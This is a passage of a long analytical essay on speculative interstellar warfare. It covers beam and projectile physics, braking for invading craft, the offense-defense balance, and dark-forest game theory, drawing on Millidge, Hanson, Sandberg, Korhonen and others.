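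The essay's second error is its claim that a beam of 10³⁵ watts would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says "a few microseconds" in his retelling. Delivering the required 10³² joules at that power takes a millisecond, and the planet would take even longer to break apart, since light takes 43 milliseconds to cross it. Microseconds would be right for the full output of a galaxy, which Ord puts at 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

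Neither mistake changes the conclusion that the beam could destroy a planet. An aperture of 5,000 kilometers would spread the beam over a spot 2.9 million kilometers in radius, and only about five millionths of the power would strike Earth. At 10³⁵ watts, that is still enough to pull the planet apart in about three and a half minutes. Even with the output of a single sunlike star, the same aperture would light Earth 11,000 times as brightly as the sun does. A civilization in Andromeda therefore wouldn't need a galaxy's power or an aperture the size of Mercury's orbit to kill everything on a planet whose position it could predict.

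*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* reaches the opposite conclusion, that beams become ineffective between galaxies, partly because of a conversion error. It correctly calculates that a planet-sized laser array would make a spot of 2.9 × 10⁹ meters at 2.5 million light years, but converts this to 20 AU instead of 0.02 AU. The beam would therefore be a million times more concentrated than the 20 AU figure implies. The paper's conclusion is better supported for sterilizing a whole galaxy, since the attacker would have to aim at an enormous number of separate places.

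It also considers using a natural beam as a weapon. Some giant black holes shoot out jets of matter, and the jet in the galaxy M87 carries perhaps 10³⁷ watts. A jet that spreads by one degree would be about 44,000 light years wide after crossing from Andromeda to the Milky Way, and would deliver less than a ten-millionth of the intensity of sunlight. Turning the black hole to aim the jet would take millions of years or more.

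To put 10³⁵ watts on one target, an attacker would need the output of about 250 million suns, each with its own array. The arrays could not coordinate a response to anything new, because an order takes up to 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like the Milky Way. They could still fire on a schedule fixed long in advance, which would work against targets whose positions could be predicted that far ahead.

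### Hitting a target that moves

An attacker has to aim a beam at the target's predicted position. If the target is L light years away, the information used to aim will be 2L years old when the beam arrives, because light takes L years to travel each way. If a free-flying habitat (an artificial world that need not orbit a star) changes its velocity by only 1 meter per second just after the observed light leaves it, it will drift 1 meter from its predicted position for every second of those 2L years. The table ignores gravity and assumes green light.

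| Distance | Aperture for a spot 300 km in radius | Age of the aim when the beam arrives | Drift after a change of 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 190 km | 20 years | 630,000 km |
| 100,000 light years | 1.9 million km | 200,000 years | 42 AU |
| 2.5 million light years | 48 million km (0.3 AU) | 5 million years | about 1,000 AU |

The attacker can respond by widening the beam to cover every place the habitat might be, which weakens it. Millidge expects this to reduce a lethal beam to moderate warmth, but the result depends on the beam's power and how much the habitat changes its velocity. At 10 light years, one star's output spread over a circle 630,000 kilometers in radius is still more than 200,000 times as intense as sunlight on Earth. The habitat would have to change its velocity by about 500 meters per second to dilute the beam to the brightness of sunlight. From Andromeda,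 one star's output spread over 1,000 AU is harmless, but 10³⁵ watts spread as widely would still be about 900 times as bright as sunlight. A velocity change of 30 meters per second would dilute that to the brightness of sunlight too. Dodging therefore works between galaxies with a modest change in velocity, but is much less reliable between neighboring stars.

A planet cannot change course, but an attacker still has to predict its motion precisely. An error of two billionths of a meter per second in its estimated velocity becomes a position error of 300 kilometers over five million years. A sensible attacker would therefore use a wider beam. One star's output, spread over a disk as wide as Earth's orbit, is still four times as bright as sunlight at Earth.

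Old information can also mislead an attacker about its target. Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's knowledge would then be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived, and a society that had looked confined to one planet might have scattered habitats through its system or sent ships to other stars. A projectile with good sensors could find some of these new targets on its approach. To reach a habitat that had drifted 1,000 AU, it would need a sideways speed of about 500 meters per second if it located the habitat 10,000 years before impact.

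### Craft that have to stop

An attacker who wants to take territory has to send something that survives its arrival. This could be a fleet or, more plausibly, self-replicating probes that build an army once they get there. Unlike a projectile, an invading craft must lose nearly all its speed, and it cannot rely on a laser in the defenders' system to slow it down.

A craft that brakes with a rocket must carry the braking fuel all the way. Wiblin describes the equipment for stopping as "basically the same amount again" as that for speeding up, but this understates the problem, because the rocket must also slow the fuel it hasn't yet burned. With an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed, the relativistic rocket equation gives a starting mass of 2.7 kilograms for every kilogram delivered if the craft stops from 10% of light speed. The starting mass rises to about 240 kilograms from 50% of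 light speed, and about 2.5 million from 90%. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into a beam of light would need a starting mass of 4.4 kilograms for every kilogram it stopped from 90% of light speed.

Braking also reveals the craft, because it has to fire its exhaust forward, toward the defenders. Millidge describes this as a gigantic beacon that would burn for thousands of years. Its brightness depends on the craft. A million-ton ship that slows from 90% of light speed over a thousand years sheds kinetic energy at an average rate of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, well over 100 times humanity's power use. A 30-gram replicator like the one Armstrong and Sandberg imagined, slowing over a century, sheds only about a megawatt, roughly the power of a small wind turbine. A rocket's exhaust would carry more energy than these figures, and most of it would go toward the target. Still, the beacon argument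 applies much more strongly to fleets than to very small probes.

Sails can replace some of the fuel. A magnetic sail is a large loop of current whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars, slowing the craft by drag. To slow down much, the craft has to sweep up at least its own mass in gas. Near the sun, a column of gas one meter square and 100 light years long holds about 0.2 grams, so a one-ton craft needs a field that covers at least 5 square kilometers to stop within that distance. Between galaxies the gas is about a million times thinner, so the craft would have to do nearly all its braking inside the galaxy it was invading. Millidge adds that the drag would heat the gas and make it glow in every direction, so the sail would not hide the craft.

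A light sail can use the target star's light to brake, but only at the end of the trip. A sail that weighs a tenth of a gram per square meter, cargo included, and passes within 0.1 AU of a sunlike star can slow by about 500 kilometers per second, less than 0.2% of light speed. A magnetic sail or a rocket would have to provide the rest of the braking.

Damage in transit is a greater problem for a replicator than for a projectile, which can lose part of its front and still work. A replicator with a damaged memory or a broken tool may never make its first copy. Even an intact replicator has to find raw material in a system that its owners may have been using for millions of years, and avoid detection while it is small. If it succeeds, Millidge notes, it can build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where the targeting information is hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

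An invader could brake much more easily by travelling slowly. At 10% of light speed, it needs little fuel and suffers far less from dust. But if the defenders see it leave a star 10 light years away, they have 90 years to prepare, compared with 13 months if it travels at 90% of light speed.

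## Whether attack or defense has the advantage

A civilization that can break up a planet in another galaxy cannot necessarily conquer that galaxy. The survivors may fight on, and the galaxy may be worth less than the resources used to conquer it. Political scientists study this problem as the offense-defense balance, which on Earth varies with place and technology. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* gives the examples of mountains, which favor defenders, and open terrain, which favors attackers. Some argue that the machine gun made the trenches of the First World War defense-dominant, meaning that holding ground required far fewer resources than taking it.

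### Destroying, capturing and profiting

The political scientist Robert Jervis, writing in 1978, split the idea into two questions. Does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attack? And with the forces that both sides already have, is it better to strike or to wait? The second question matters most when fear drives the attack. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned the first into a ratio:

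balance = (cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory) / (cost of the defender's forces)

A ratio of three means the attacker has to outspend the defender three to one. Glaser and Kaufmann keep this ratio separate from each side's wealth, so a rich enough attacker can still win when defense has the advantage.

The ratio is about taking territory. Destroying it is usually easier, and making a profit from it is harder. An attacker's expected profit is roughly

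p · s · V − C

where p is the chance of capturing the territory, V is what the territory was worth before the war, s is the share of that worth that survives, and C is what the attacker spends. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 units, the attacker has a 60% chance of taking it, a fifth of its worth survives, and the war costs 15 units. The attacker will probably win, but on average it loses 3 units. A side that only wanted the galaxy ruined might get that for much less than 15. Arguments about war in space often slide from the first of these abilities to the last, so it helps to ask each time which one the evidence supports.

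### A war between two galaxies

Millidge considers a war between two equally strong Kardashev III civilizations, with the attacker in Andromeda and the defender in the Milky Way. The attacker spends millions of years mapping its target, then tries to make all its laser beams and projectiles arrive at the same time. The lasers hit targets that cannot move, such as planets, the Dyson swarms around stars and any industry around the central black hole. The projectiles pursue mobile targets, and near the end of their flight they split into volleys of smaller projectiles that swerve at random.

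An attacker that times both weapons to arrive together loses the laser's surprise unless it can hide the projectile launches, a drawback Millidge doesn't mention. Projectiles travelling at 90% of light speed otherwise give the defender about 280,000 years of warning.

The first wave concentrates on the defender's industry, sensors and defensive lasers so that later waves get through more easily. The attacker then has to keep firing without knowing what it has hit, because it sees the result of its first laser shots only five million years after firing them. When it judges that the defenses have worn down, it sends self-replicating probes to settle in the gaps, build from the wreckage, and eventually fire lasers from inside the defender's galaxy.

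Millidge's defender has prepared for all of this. It has drawn the hydrogen out of its stars and shared it among billions of mobile habitats, each with enough fusion fuel for billions of years. Anything large changes its orbit every few thousand years. Whatever has to stay in one place, such as a power station at the central black hole, is expendable. The defender keeps spare factories cold and switched off on obscure orbits, and copies of every important mind in many places. Its sensors extend far outside the galaxy, beyond clouds of dust it has laid to damage incoming projectiles and make them glow. Overlapping groups of lasers deflect what the sensors find, and an internal fleet hunts for replicators before they can grow.

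The defender also keeps weapons for a second strike, meaning retaliation after an attack. This is the weakest part of the plan, because an attacker that expects retaliation has millions of years to protect itself by dispersing into a fleet of habitats, as the defender does.

Several of the physical claims are open to dispute. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of the essay, objects to Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole, since gravity bends light around the hole and can concentrate it on the far side. It also argues that deflecting projectiles takes a lot of energy, and estimates that pushing a million-ton projectile sideways at 25 meters per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of light speed that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even by this estimate the defender uses a millionth of the attacker's energy. The real ratio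 would be less lopsided, because a defender has to fire light at many places where a swerving projectile might be, and most of it misses.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would probably survive, and that the attacker would use more resources in the war than it could recover from the ruins. The essay supports the first claim better than the second, because Millidge explains why each weapon takes more resources to use than to resist but never adds up either side's total. The second claim is still plausible under the profit formula, because the attacker would win mainly by wrecking the galaxy it wants, so s falls as p rises.

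Wiblin draws the hopeful conclusion that the universe would settle into a stable patchwork, with each galaxy belonging to whoever got there first. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips, as in the old thought experiment, would leave its neighbors alone, because it would end up with more paperclips by using and guarding its own galaxy.

### What the defense costs

Spreading out for safety has a serious drawback even if nobody ever attacks, because large minds work best when their parts are close together. A signal takes about 700 million times as long to travel between habitats a light year apart as to cross a computer the size of the Earth. If a civilization kept each mind within a single habitat, the loss would fall mainly on the largest minds and on work that requires many minds to think together. Millidge adds that a civilization could not stay compact in peacetime and spread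 out when war came, because a laser attack would arrive without warning.

Time limits the removal of a star's gas more than energy does. Lifting a kilogram of hydrogen off a sunlike star takes about 0.03% of the energy that fusing it would release, but the star's own light would need roughly 30 million years to power the removal of all its gas. Long before then, a civilization could move its people and industry into habitats, with a little of the gas. Most of its fuel would still be in places an enemy could predict.

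These drawbacks raise one objection to the whole argument. If the most productive structures are too large or delicate to dodge attacks, a civilization must either leave them exposed or do without them. Defense might then take few resources to operate but still remove much of the territory's value. This would not necessarily help an attacker, who would have to live in the same dispersed way after winning. But neighbors who rely on defense to keep the peace would be poorer than neighbors who trust each other.

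### How distance changes the balance

Millidge's two galaxies are close by cosmic standards, which makes attack easier than it would be over longer distances. Between clusters of galaxies, the delays grow to tens or hundreds of millions of years, and offense eventually becomes hopeless. Between neighboring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, Millidge finds attack and defense "much more finely balanced", with only a slight edge for defenders, because the attacker's information is fresher and projectiles are harder to pick out against the clutter inside a galaxy.

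Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that the advantage may shift between attack and defense more than once as the scale grows. In orbit around the Earth, everything is close together and moves fast, so missiles, lasers and debris threaten everyone. Across the solar system, defenders gain, because a missile takes months to reach Mars and its target can move in the meantime. Better engines would make whole star systems easy to reach, which could make war feasible again. At the scale of a galaxy, fighting may again take too long to be worthwhile. On the largest scales, cosmic expansion carries the combatants apart. Sandberg calls the middle of this range very unclear, and which side has the advantage there depends on engines that nobody has designed.

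Whether conflict within galaxies or between them matters more depends on where civilizations meet. At the territory sizes that Hanson and colleagues estimate, borders would divide fewer than one galaxy in a thousand. The rest of the frontier would run through the gaps between galaxies, where the case for defense is strongest. Millidge therefore expects short, early wars only where two groups of settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time. Cases where neither attack nor defense has a clear advantage are more relevant to groups that share a galaxy from the start, as humanity's descendants might.

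*Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk by Sandberg known from Aaron King's written summary, lists three things that would keep the peace along such a frontier: flat borders combined with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies. Each makes attacking less worthwhile in a different way. On a flat border neither side surrounds the other, and with equal technology neither has a better weapon, so the chance of capture is low. An advantage for defenders means that an attacker must use more resources. A losing defender that burns its fuel or drops its matter into black holes leaves less to capture.

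Mutually assured destruction is not on the list because Sandberg thinks it fails at large enough scales. The summary doesn't say why, but light lag is one reason. Retaliation against a civilization spread over a billion light years would reach only its nearest parts for a very long time, and would arrive millions of years after the decision it was supposed to deter.

### Massing forces at the border

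Hanson reaches a darker conclusion from similar premises in *An Alien War Nightmare*, a 2022 post that appears in the collection *Our Future*. He agrees that mature civilizations would keep valuable things on unpredictable courses and away from stars that an enemy could blow up. He infers that the side with more resources near the point of conflict usually wins there. If the parts of a civilization cooperate better with each other than with outsiders, they will expect trouble at the border and start sending resources there in case the neighbor is doing the same. One side may eventually accumulate so much more that the other surrenders or flees without a fight.

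Whether attack or defense has the advantage depends on how fast a civilization can move bulk supplies. Settlers can expand at half the speed of light by sending tiny seeds that grow on arrival, but an army needs its fuel shipped in bulk. Hanson guesses that shipping resources faster than about 2% of light speed might be prohibitively wasteful, which is roughly consistent with the energy required. At 2% of light speed, a load of hydrogen has kinetic energy equal to 3% of the energy that fusing it would release. The two are about equal at 12% of light speed, and at half of light speed the kinetic energy is 22 times larger. Faster shipments would be worthwhile only if the civilization could recover that energy on arrival.

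Hanson thinks a front moving at about 2% of light speed might still take a neighbor's whole territory in the roughly hundred billion years before galaxy clusters lose contact. Cosmic expansion makes this much less likely. Light that leaves today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, so a front that leaves today and keeps to 2% of light speed can reach only those now within 330 million light years. It could nearly cross the smallest territories in Hanson and colleagues' estimates, but could take only a strip of the largest, which are about 2.5 billion light years wide.

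The waste could be serious even if no territory changed hands. Civilizations would have to decide how much to arm long before they knew anything about their neighbors. Two well-prepared civilizations might meet, find themselves evenly matched, and never use the forces on which they had spent much of their wealth. Hanson presents this waste as the result of several conditions holding together. Civilizations would need to plan for the very long term and have cheap, fast transport for military resources. Those resources would have to be hard to convert back to peaceful uses, and the advantage of defense would have to be small. Governments would have to be strong enough to tax the interior, yet too weak to stop their border regions from surrendering.

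The requirement for strong government may be the hardest to meet. Hanson's own *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* argues that colonies are very hard to control from the center, because waiting for approval across interstellar distances slows every decision. A civilization that cannot govern its colonies will also struggle to tax them. Settlers could carry the policy with them from the start, but it would then rest on guesses about aliens nobody had met.

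Hanson also points out that three civilizations will meet along a line. Even if all three are equal there, two can combine against the third and partly surround it as they advance. Each therefore has a reason to seem similar to the others, in the hope of being chosen as an ally. Millidge leaves out coalitions, which can help either attackers or defenders. The Nautilus article *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports Korhonen's argument that even far superior aliens would be unlikely to attack humanity, and suggests that neighbors might see the aggression and join the battle.

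### Unequal, unprepared or hostile in other ways

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* accepts that Millidge's conclusion is probably right, but calls the argument circular because it assumes that the two sides are equal. The charge is only partly fair, because the cost ratio doesn't depend on equality and determines how unequal the sides must be before an attack succeeds. But equal civilizations may not be equally matched in a particular battle. A civilization with a million galaxies could aim many of its lasers at one galaxy on its border, and the victim's distant allies could not send their defenses there in time.

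One reply to Wiblin is that a civilization with a billion-year head start could overwhelm a younger one. Dispersal is a good defense against this when the weapon is a laser. A beam spread over twice the width needs four times the power to stay as bright, so the change in speed that a habitat needs to stay safe grows only with the square root of the attacker's power. If a change of 30 meters per second is enough against one galaxy's lasers, about 950 meters per second is enough against a thousand galaxies'. But ten times as many projectiles require roughly ten times as much defense, and a large enough swarm would eventually break through.

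A head start may also bring territory without bringing better weapons. Hanson guesses that civilizations come close to the limits of technology after a few million years. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that castles and trenches never gave defenders on Earth a lasting advantage, because somebody found a way around them. Once nothing important is left to invent, whichever of attack or defense has the advantage could keep it permanently, but nobody knows which it would be.

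The assumption of full preparation is more doubtful, especially at a frontier. When two expanding civilizations meet, the galaxies along their border are the ones they settled most recently. Those galaxies may have few sensors and little industry, and most of their hydrogen will still be in stars. Millidge says an attacker might need few resources to defeat such a young civilization in a first strike. The attacker's nearest bases would usually be just as new, which limits what it can send, but lasers from its older regions could still help.

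New physics could favor either attack or defense. Wormholes, if they existed, would remove the distances that protect defenders, though defenders could also use them to bring reinforcements. Vacuum decay would be a nearly perfect weapon for destruction but useless for conquest, because it would leave nothing to own. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that even vacuum decay would be a local disaster, since cosmic expansion would keep it from reaching everything.

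Millidge sets aside espionage, hacking and persuasion, arguing that cryptography favors defenders and that a mature civilization would constantly correct errors in its own thinking. Hanson also doubts that malicious messages would do much against mature civilizations. Sandberg, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that computer viruses and clever ideas may be the most dangerous weapons of future war, because the more an attacker knows about a target, the less energy it needs to do harm. An attacker who knows only a target's rough location has to blow up the whole area, while one who knows the target's beliefs might only need to send a persuasive letter.

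If Sandberg is right, some of the defender's advantages disappear. Sending a message between galaxies takes almost no resources, and a successful one captures its target undamaged, which keeps p and s high and C low. Dispersal would not weaken a message as it weakens a beam, because every habitat that listens receives a full copy. Light lag would still slow the attacker, who would have to wait millions of years to see how the victims responded and adjust the message. But nobody has shown that a distant civilization could learn enough about alien minds to subvert them, and a defender can refuse to run or read what it receives.

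The arguments above assume an attacker that wants resources. Nautilus cites a historian's finding that 14 of the 20 wars fought between 1878 and 1918 had economic causes, so six had other causes. A civilization that hates its neighbor's way of life may care only about destroying it, and will not be deterred because an attack is unprofitable. Millidge allows that it could bombard a neighbor more or less forever, with a small but real loss of its own resources. Wiblin answers that such a campaign would be visible across the universe and might provoke others, and that an attacker who wants to stop a particular practice could probably do so with fewer resources by negotiating. The same attacker could also use threats, which don't require conquest.

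### Why a single planet gets no protection

Humanity has none of the defender's advantages, because it has not yet spread out and Earth's orbit is predictable for millions of years. *Colder War*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists the features of the early Cold War that made a first strike compelling: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could block them, and the victim could not see them coming in time to act. A laser attack on a planet fits that description closely.

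Sandberg replies to Gwern that spreading out removes most of the danger. Even a space station that makes small corrections to its orbit may be 100 meters from where an attacker expected it, which can be enough to make an asteroid miss. Millidge goes further and recommends urgently moving a sensible fraction of civilization into free-flying habitats, well away from planets and stars, as a backup. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have such backups within a thousand years and that the danger before then is low. A Kardashev III civilization with good telescopes could have seen life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and none has attacked.

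That record is weaker evidence than it looks. If aliens had sterilized Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so survivors on any planet will find a peaceful past. Sandberg describes the same bias in the 80,000 Hours interview, using asteroid impacts as the example. The record is also little evidence about attackers who ignore forests and destroy only industrial rivals. Heavy industry is about 200 years old, so a laser fired in response could have reached Earth by now only if it came from within about 100 light years.

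### Whoever settles first

If taking settled territory uses more resources than it yields, the first owners will usually keep it. Millidge infers that civilizations should settle early, since latecomers will not be able to take territory that others already hold. Wiblin calls the result a cosmic land grab, in which a few million years of settlement largely decide who owns each galaxy from then on.

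MacAskill applies the same reasoning to star systems that humanity's descendants might settle. If star systems are strongly defense-dominant, their first distribution could last indefinitely. Under finders keepers, whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began would keep that power from then on. An auction would favor whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed allocation could make a mistake permanent. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds that the choice of how to allocate the stars could come soon after AI speeds up technological progress, because launching the probes would take so little of the sun's output.

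Millidge's analysis gives good support for lasting ownership of whole galaxies, but it finds only a slight defensive advantage between neighboring stars, which is the scale that matters for MacAskill's argument. A group that claimed most of the nearby stars might therefore lose some of them to a stronger neighbor unless law or treaty backed its claim. MacAskill's conclusion is conditional, and the condition is less well supported inside the Milky Way than beyond it.

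A single probe that arrives first can claim a galaxy but cannot yet defend it, and a second group that lands within the next few hundred thousand years may find most of the stars still empty. The advantage goes to whoever first builds sensors, lasers and dispersed industry across the galaxy, so a civilization that raced ahead and left thin settlements behind could lose them to a slower neighbor that stopped to build.

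## Why a civilization might strike first

Taking a defended galaxy is rarely worthwhile, but a civilization might attack a neighbor out of fear, even if it doesn't want the neighbor's territory. If each side would prefer peace but suspects the other of preparing an attack, both may attack to avoid being hit first. This is called a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no ruler above them fight partly for safety.

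### How much suspicion it takes

Suppose civilizations A and B have found each other, and each must either wait or strike. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both civilizations do best if both wait. A gets 10 if both wait and only 8 if it strikes while B waits, so A would not strike out of greed. But if B strikes, A gets 4 by striking too and 0 by waiting. Let r be the probability A assigns to B striking. A's expected payoff is 10(1 − r) from waiting and 8(1 − r) + 4r from striking, so striking is better when r exceeds one third.

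This kind of game is a stag hunt. Mutual waiting and mutual striking are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Peace is better for both, but striking is the safer choice for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to wait or strike. Game theorists call the safer option risk-dominant, and have shown that players who observe the payoffs with small errors tend to choose it.

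Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, replaces the invented payoffs with chances of survival. Let q be the chance that a strike destroys its target, M the loss from extinction and K the cost of a strike. A civilization that waits dies with probability rq. One that strikes dies only if its own strike fails and the target's return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − q)q. Striking is therefore better when

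r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

If extinction is vastly worse than the cost of a strike, the last term almost vanishes and the threshold is about 1 − q. The suspicion needed to justify a strike is then about 10% with weapons that work nine times in ten, and 80% with weapons that work one time in five. Even an enormous M cannot push the threshold below 1 − q, because a failed strike also risks extinction.

A successful strike across light years removes only part of the danger, although the formula assumes that it removes all of it. If B is 100 light years away, A's weapon takes at least a century to arrive, and anything B launches in the meantime will still reach A. A first strike therefore protects A only from attacks that B would have launched more than a century from now, and A can know very little about those.

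### The dark forest argument, premise by premise

The best-known case for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). In the novel, survival is every civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and a harmless neighbor may suddenly develop superior technology. The conclusion is that a civilization should stay hidden and destroy any other it finds. Ou's reconstruction shows that some of these premises contribute more to the conclusion than others.

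The premise that survival comes first is plausible for many kinds of aliens. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any civilization would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any ultimate goal. In Ou's model, this premise makes hiding attractive but justifies striking only above the threshold.

The model does not include finite resources. Competition for them might make neighbors more hostile, but the trap applies equally to civilizations that have all they need.

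Unknowable intentions matter much more. If A could verify that B would not strike, waiting would always be better. The novel adds a "chain of suspicion", in which A fears B, B fears A's fear, and so on. Suppose 10% of civilizations would strike no matter what. If the share of peaceful civilizations that strike out of fear always equals the estimated danger, that estimate climbs from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and eventually toward 100%. Ou points out that the novel's premises don't support that rule. If peaceful civilizations instead strike only when the danger exceeds 30%, an initial danger of 10% provokes none of them and the estimate stays at 10%, while an initial danger above 30% makes them all strike at once.

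The possibility of sudden technological growth raises the initial estimate of how dangerous a neighbor is. Suppose a neighbor has a 5% chance of being hostile now and, if it isn't, a 20% chance of becoming a lethal threat before A can check again. The combined danger is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. This calculation assumes that a neighbor able to destroy A will also want to, which doesn't follow from sudden growth alone. The risk of sudden growth also applies mainly to young civilizations. If technology approaches its limits after a few million years, as Hanson guesses, old neighbors have little room left to advance.

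The novel's conclusion also requires strikes to succeed often enough. Ignoring the cost of a strike, Ou finds that striking is risk-dominant when its probability of success, q, exceeds (1 − π)/2, where π is the starting level of danger. With almost no danger, strikes must succeed about half the time. With a danger of 24%, they must succeed just over 38% of the time.

The case for hiding is stronger than the case for striking, because it requires only that some civilizations are hostile and that broadcasting makes detection more likely. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of detection by one percentage point, and detection raises the chance of extinction by five points. Broadcasting then adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A civilization should hide if it values survival more than 2,000 times as much as the benefits of contact and the resources saved by not hiding combined.

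However, the astronomer Seth Shostak suggests in National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* that a civilization's attempts to hide may be too crude to work. Hiding would be even harder for an expanding civilization that encloses its stars.

### Simulated dark forests

Ou tested these conclusions in two small simulated universes. In one, a hundred civilizations inherited their habits from earlier survivors, a tenth were hostile, and 70% of strikes succeeded. Broadcasting fell from 70% of civilizations to at most 5% in all twelve runs, as the argument for hiding predicts. Striking fell to at most 2%, although the formula makes it risk-dominant at these settings and so predicts that it would spread. The formula assumes that both sides have found each other. In the simulation, attackers mostly hit neighbors that had not yet noticed them, so they removed few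 real threats and often revealed themselves. Striking survived only when hostile civilizations were common, strikes nearly always succeeded, and nobody else could see the strikes.

In the other simulation, civilizations grow at different rates and make decisions using Ou's formulas, extended to cover unequal strength. Non-hostile civilizations typically attacked 68% of the neighbors they found that were at least five times weaker, 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. Removing every hostile civilization made almost no difference. Making strikes use a hundred times more resources almost ended the attacks, and giving every civilization the same fixed strength ended them. Ou chose the settings and does not present the results as evidence about the real universe, but they show that fear alone can lead the strong to attack the weak when attacking takes few resources, even while equals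 rarely attack each other.

### Whether talking would help

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) give a philosophical reason to expect that civilizations could not know each other's intentions. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. People can learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do, but an interstellar message arrives without context, and a reply may take centuries. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis infer that exchanging signals cannot be meaningful communication, and that fear could then push both sides into a Hobbesian trap. They call contact an underestimated existential risk and say that it would be dangerous to publicize where aliens live.

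*First Attack, Final Offensive* reaches its result by adapting a two-player game of the Cold War. It does not recommend an attack, noting that the conclusion that humanity ought to strike first "might be premature" (Dam, 2026).

The translation problem is most serious for a short-lived species exchanging messages with a distant civilization. Expanding civilizations might share a frontier for millions of years. Outposts one light year apart could exchange a message and a reply every two years, watch each other's behavior and gradually build a common context. But understanding a neighbor's promises would not make them credible, because a hostile civilization could make the same ones.

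Another response is to question whether players would choose the safer option. *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (Koberlein, 2023) reports Steven Firth's argument that the trap arises only because both sides are risk-averse. Firth expects aliens to see the large benefits of sharing knowledge, because he thinks no species could develop advanced technology without cooperating. His argument implies that r in the payoff table is probably below one third. He may be right, but cooperation within a species does not show how that species would treat outsiders.

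### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen gives a different reason for restraint, one that does not require trust. In 1954 a study group for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. Advocates of restraint won that debate, partly because any attack would almost certainly have brought retaliation. An interstellar attacker would face a similar risk, and its information about the target would be much older.

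To escape punishment, the attacker must identify everything it needs to destroy, hit it all, and permanently remove the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilization able and willing to attack the aggressor afterward. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no one else responds)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, its chance of punishment is still 18.5%, and at 90% it is 34%. To bring that below 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

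Even a few survivors could be a problem for the attacker. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people, growing by 1% a year, would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but even that is short for an attacker hoping for permanent safety. The victim may also have sent out colony ships before the weapons arrived.

Witnesses to an attack may be relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies that have become independent. They would probably be in contact with the home world and could pass on a warning. An attacker also can't be sure its target is as weak as it looks. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that a war galleon would be safe there. An advanced civilization might build a primitive-looking decoy to draw out aggressors.

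The formula overstates the danger to the attacker because it counts every failed strike as certain to bring retaliation. Korhonen accepts that survivors might be unable to retaliate, or might prefer not to attract attention. The formula also leaves out the danger of waiting. If retaliation would do as much damage as being struck first, a civilization that saw a 30% chance of being attacked if it waited might accept an 18.5% risk of retaliation.

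Korhonen uses a benchmark from nuclear strategy to estimate how much retaliation would deter an attack. Some analysts consider the loss of ten cities enough to deter the United States, and even its ten largest cities hold less than 8% of its population. Korhonen therefore suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of everything a civilization has might be enough. A single projectile could do far more damage than that to a civilization on one planet, but for a civilization that holds a million galaxies, even 1% means destroying 10,000 of them.

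Sandberg's view that mutually assured destruction fails at the largest scales is therefore compatible with Korhonen's argument, which concerns much smaller civilizations. Size also weakens the motive for striking out of fear, because a civilization too widely spread for retaliation to hurt has little to fear from a surprise attack. The worrying case is a very large civilization beside a very small one. Korhonen thinks the large one would have no reason to attack a neighbor that could never threaten it. But if it expected the small one to grow, it might attack while it was still safe to do so.

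Sandberg has also considered whether automated killers could already be enforcing a dark forest. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Where are the aliens?*, that a fast-moving civilization might become very hard to wipe out only 100 to 200 years after its first radio signals. The killers would therefore have to act within about a century, and humanity is still here. Rival strains of such machines would also fight each other, and astronomers should be able to see that war. Sandberg gives the idea a probability of about 1% or less.

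### What one neighbor implies about others

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding a civilization nearby is a reason to fear it less. If the galaxy held only two civilizations, they would be very unlikely to be close together, so a close neighbor suggests that there are many others. If civilizations are typically 100 light years apart, a disk the size of the Milky Way would hold nearly eight million of them. If they usually attacked on sight, the neighbor would probably not have survived to be found. Jebari and Asker infer that something restrains civilizations from attacking, and that two of them could avoid striking out of mutual fear if each assumed that the other was unlikely to attack.

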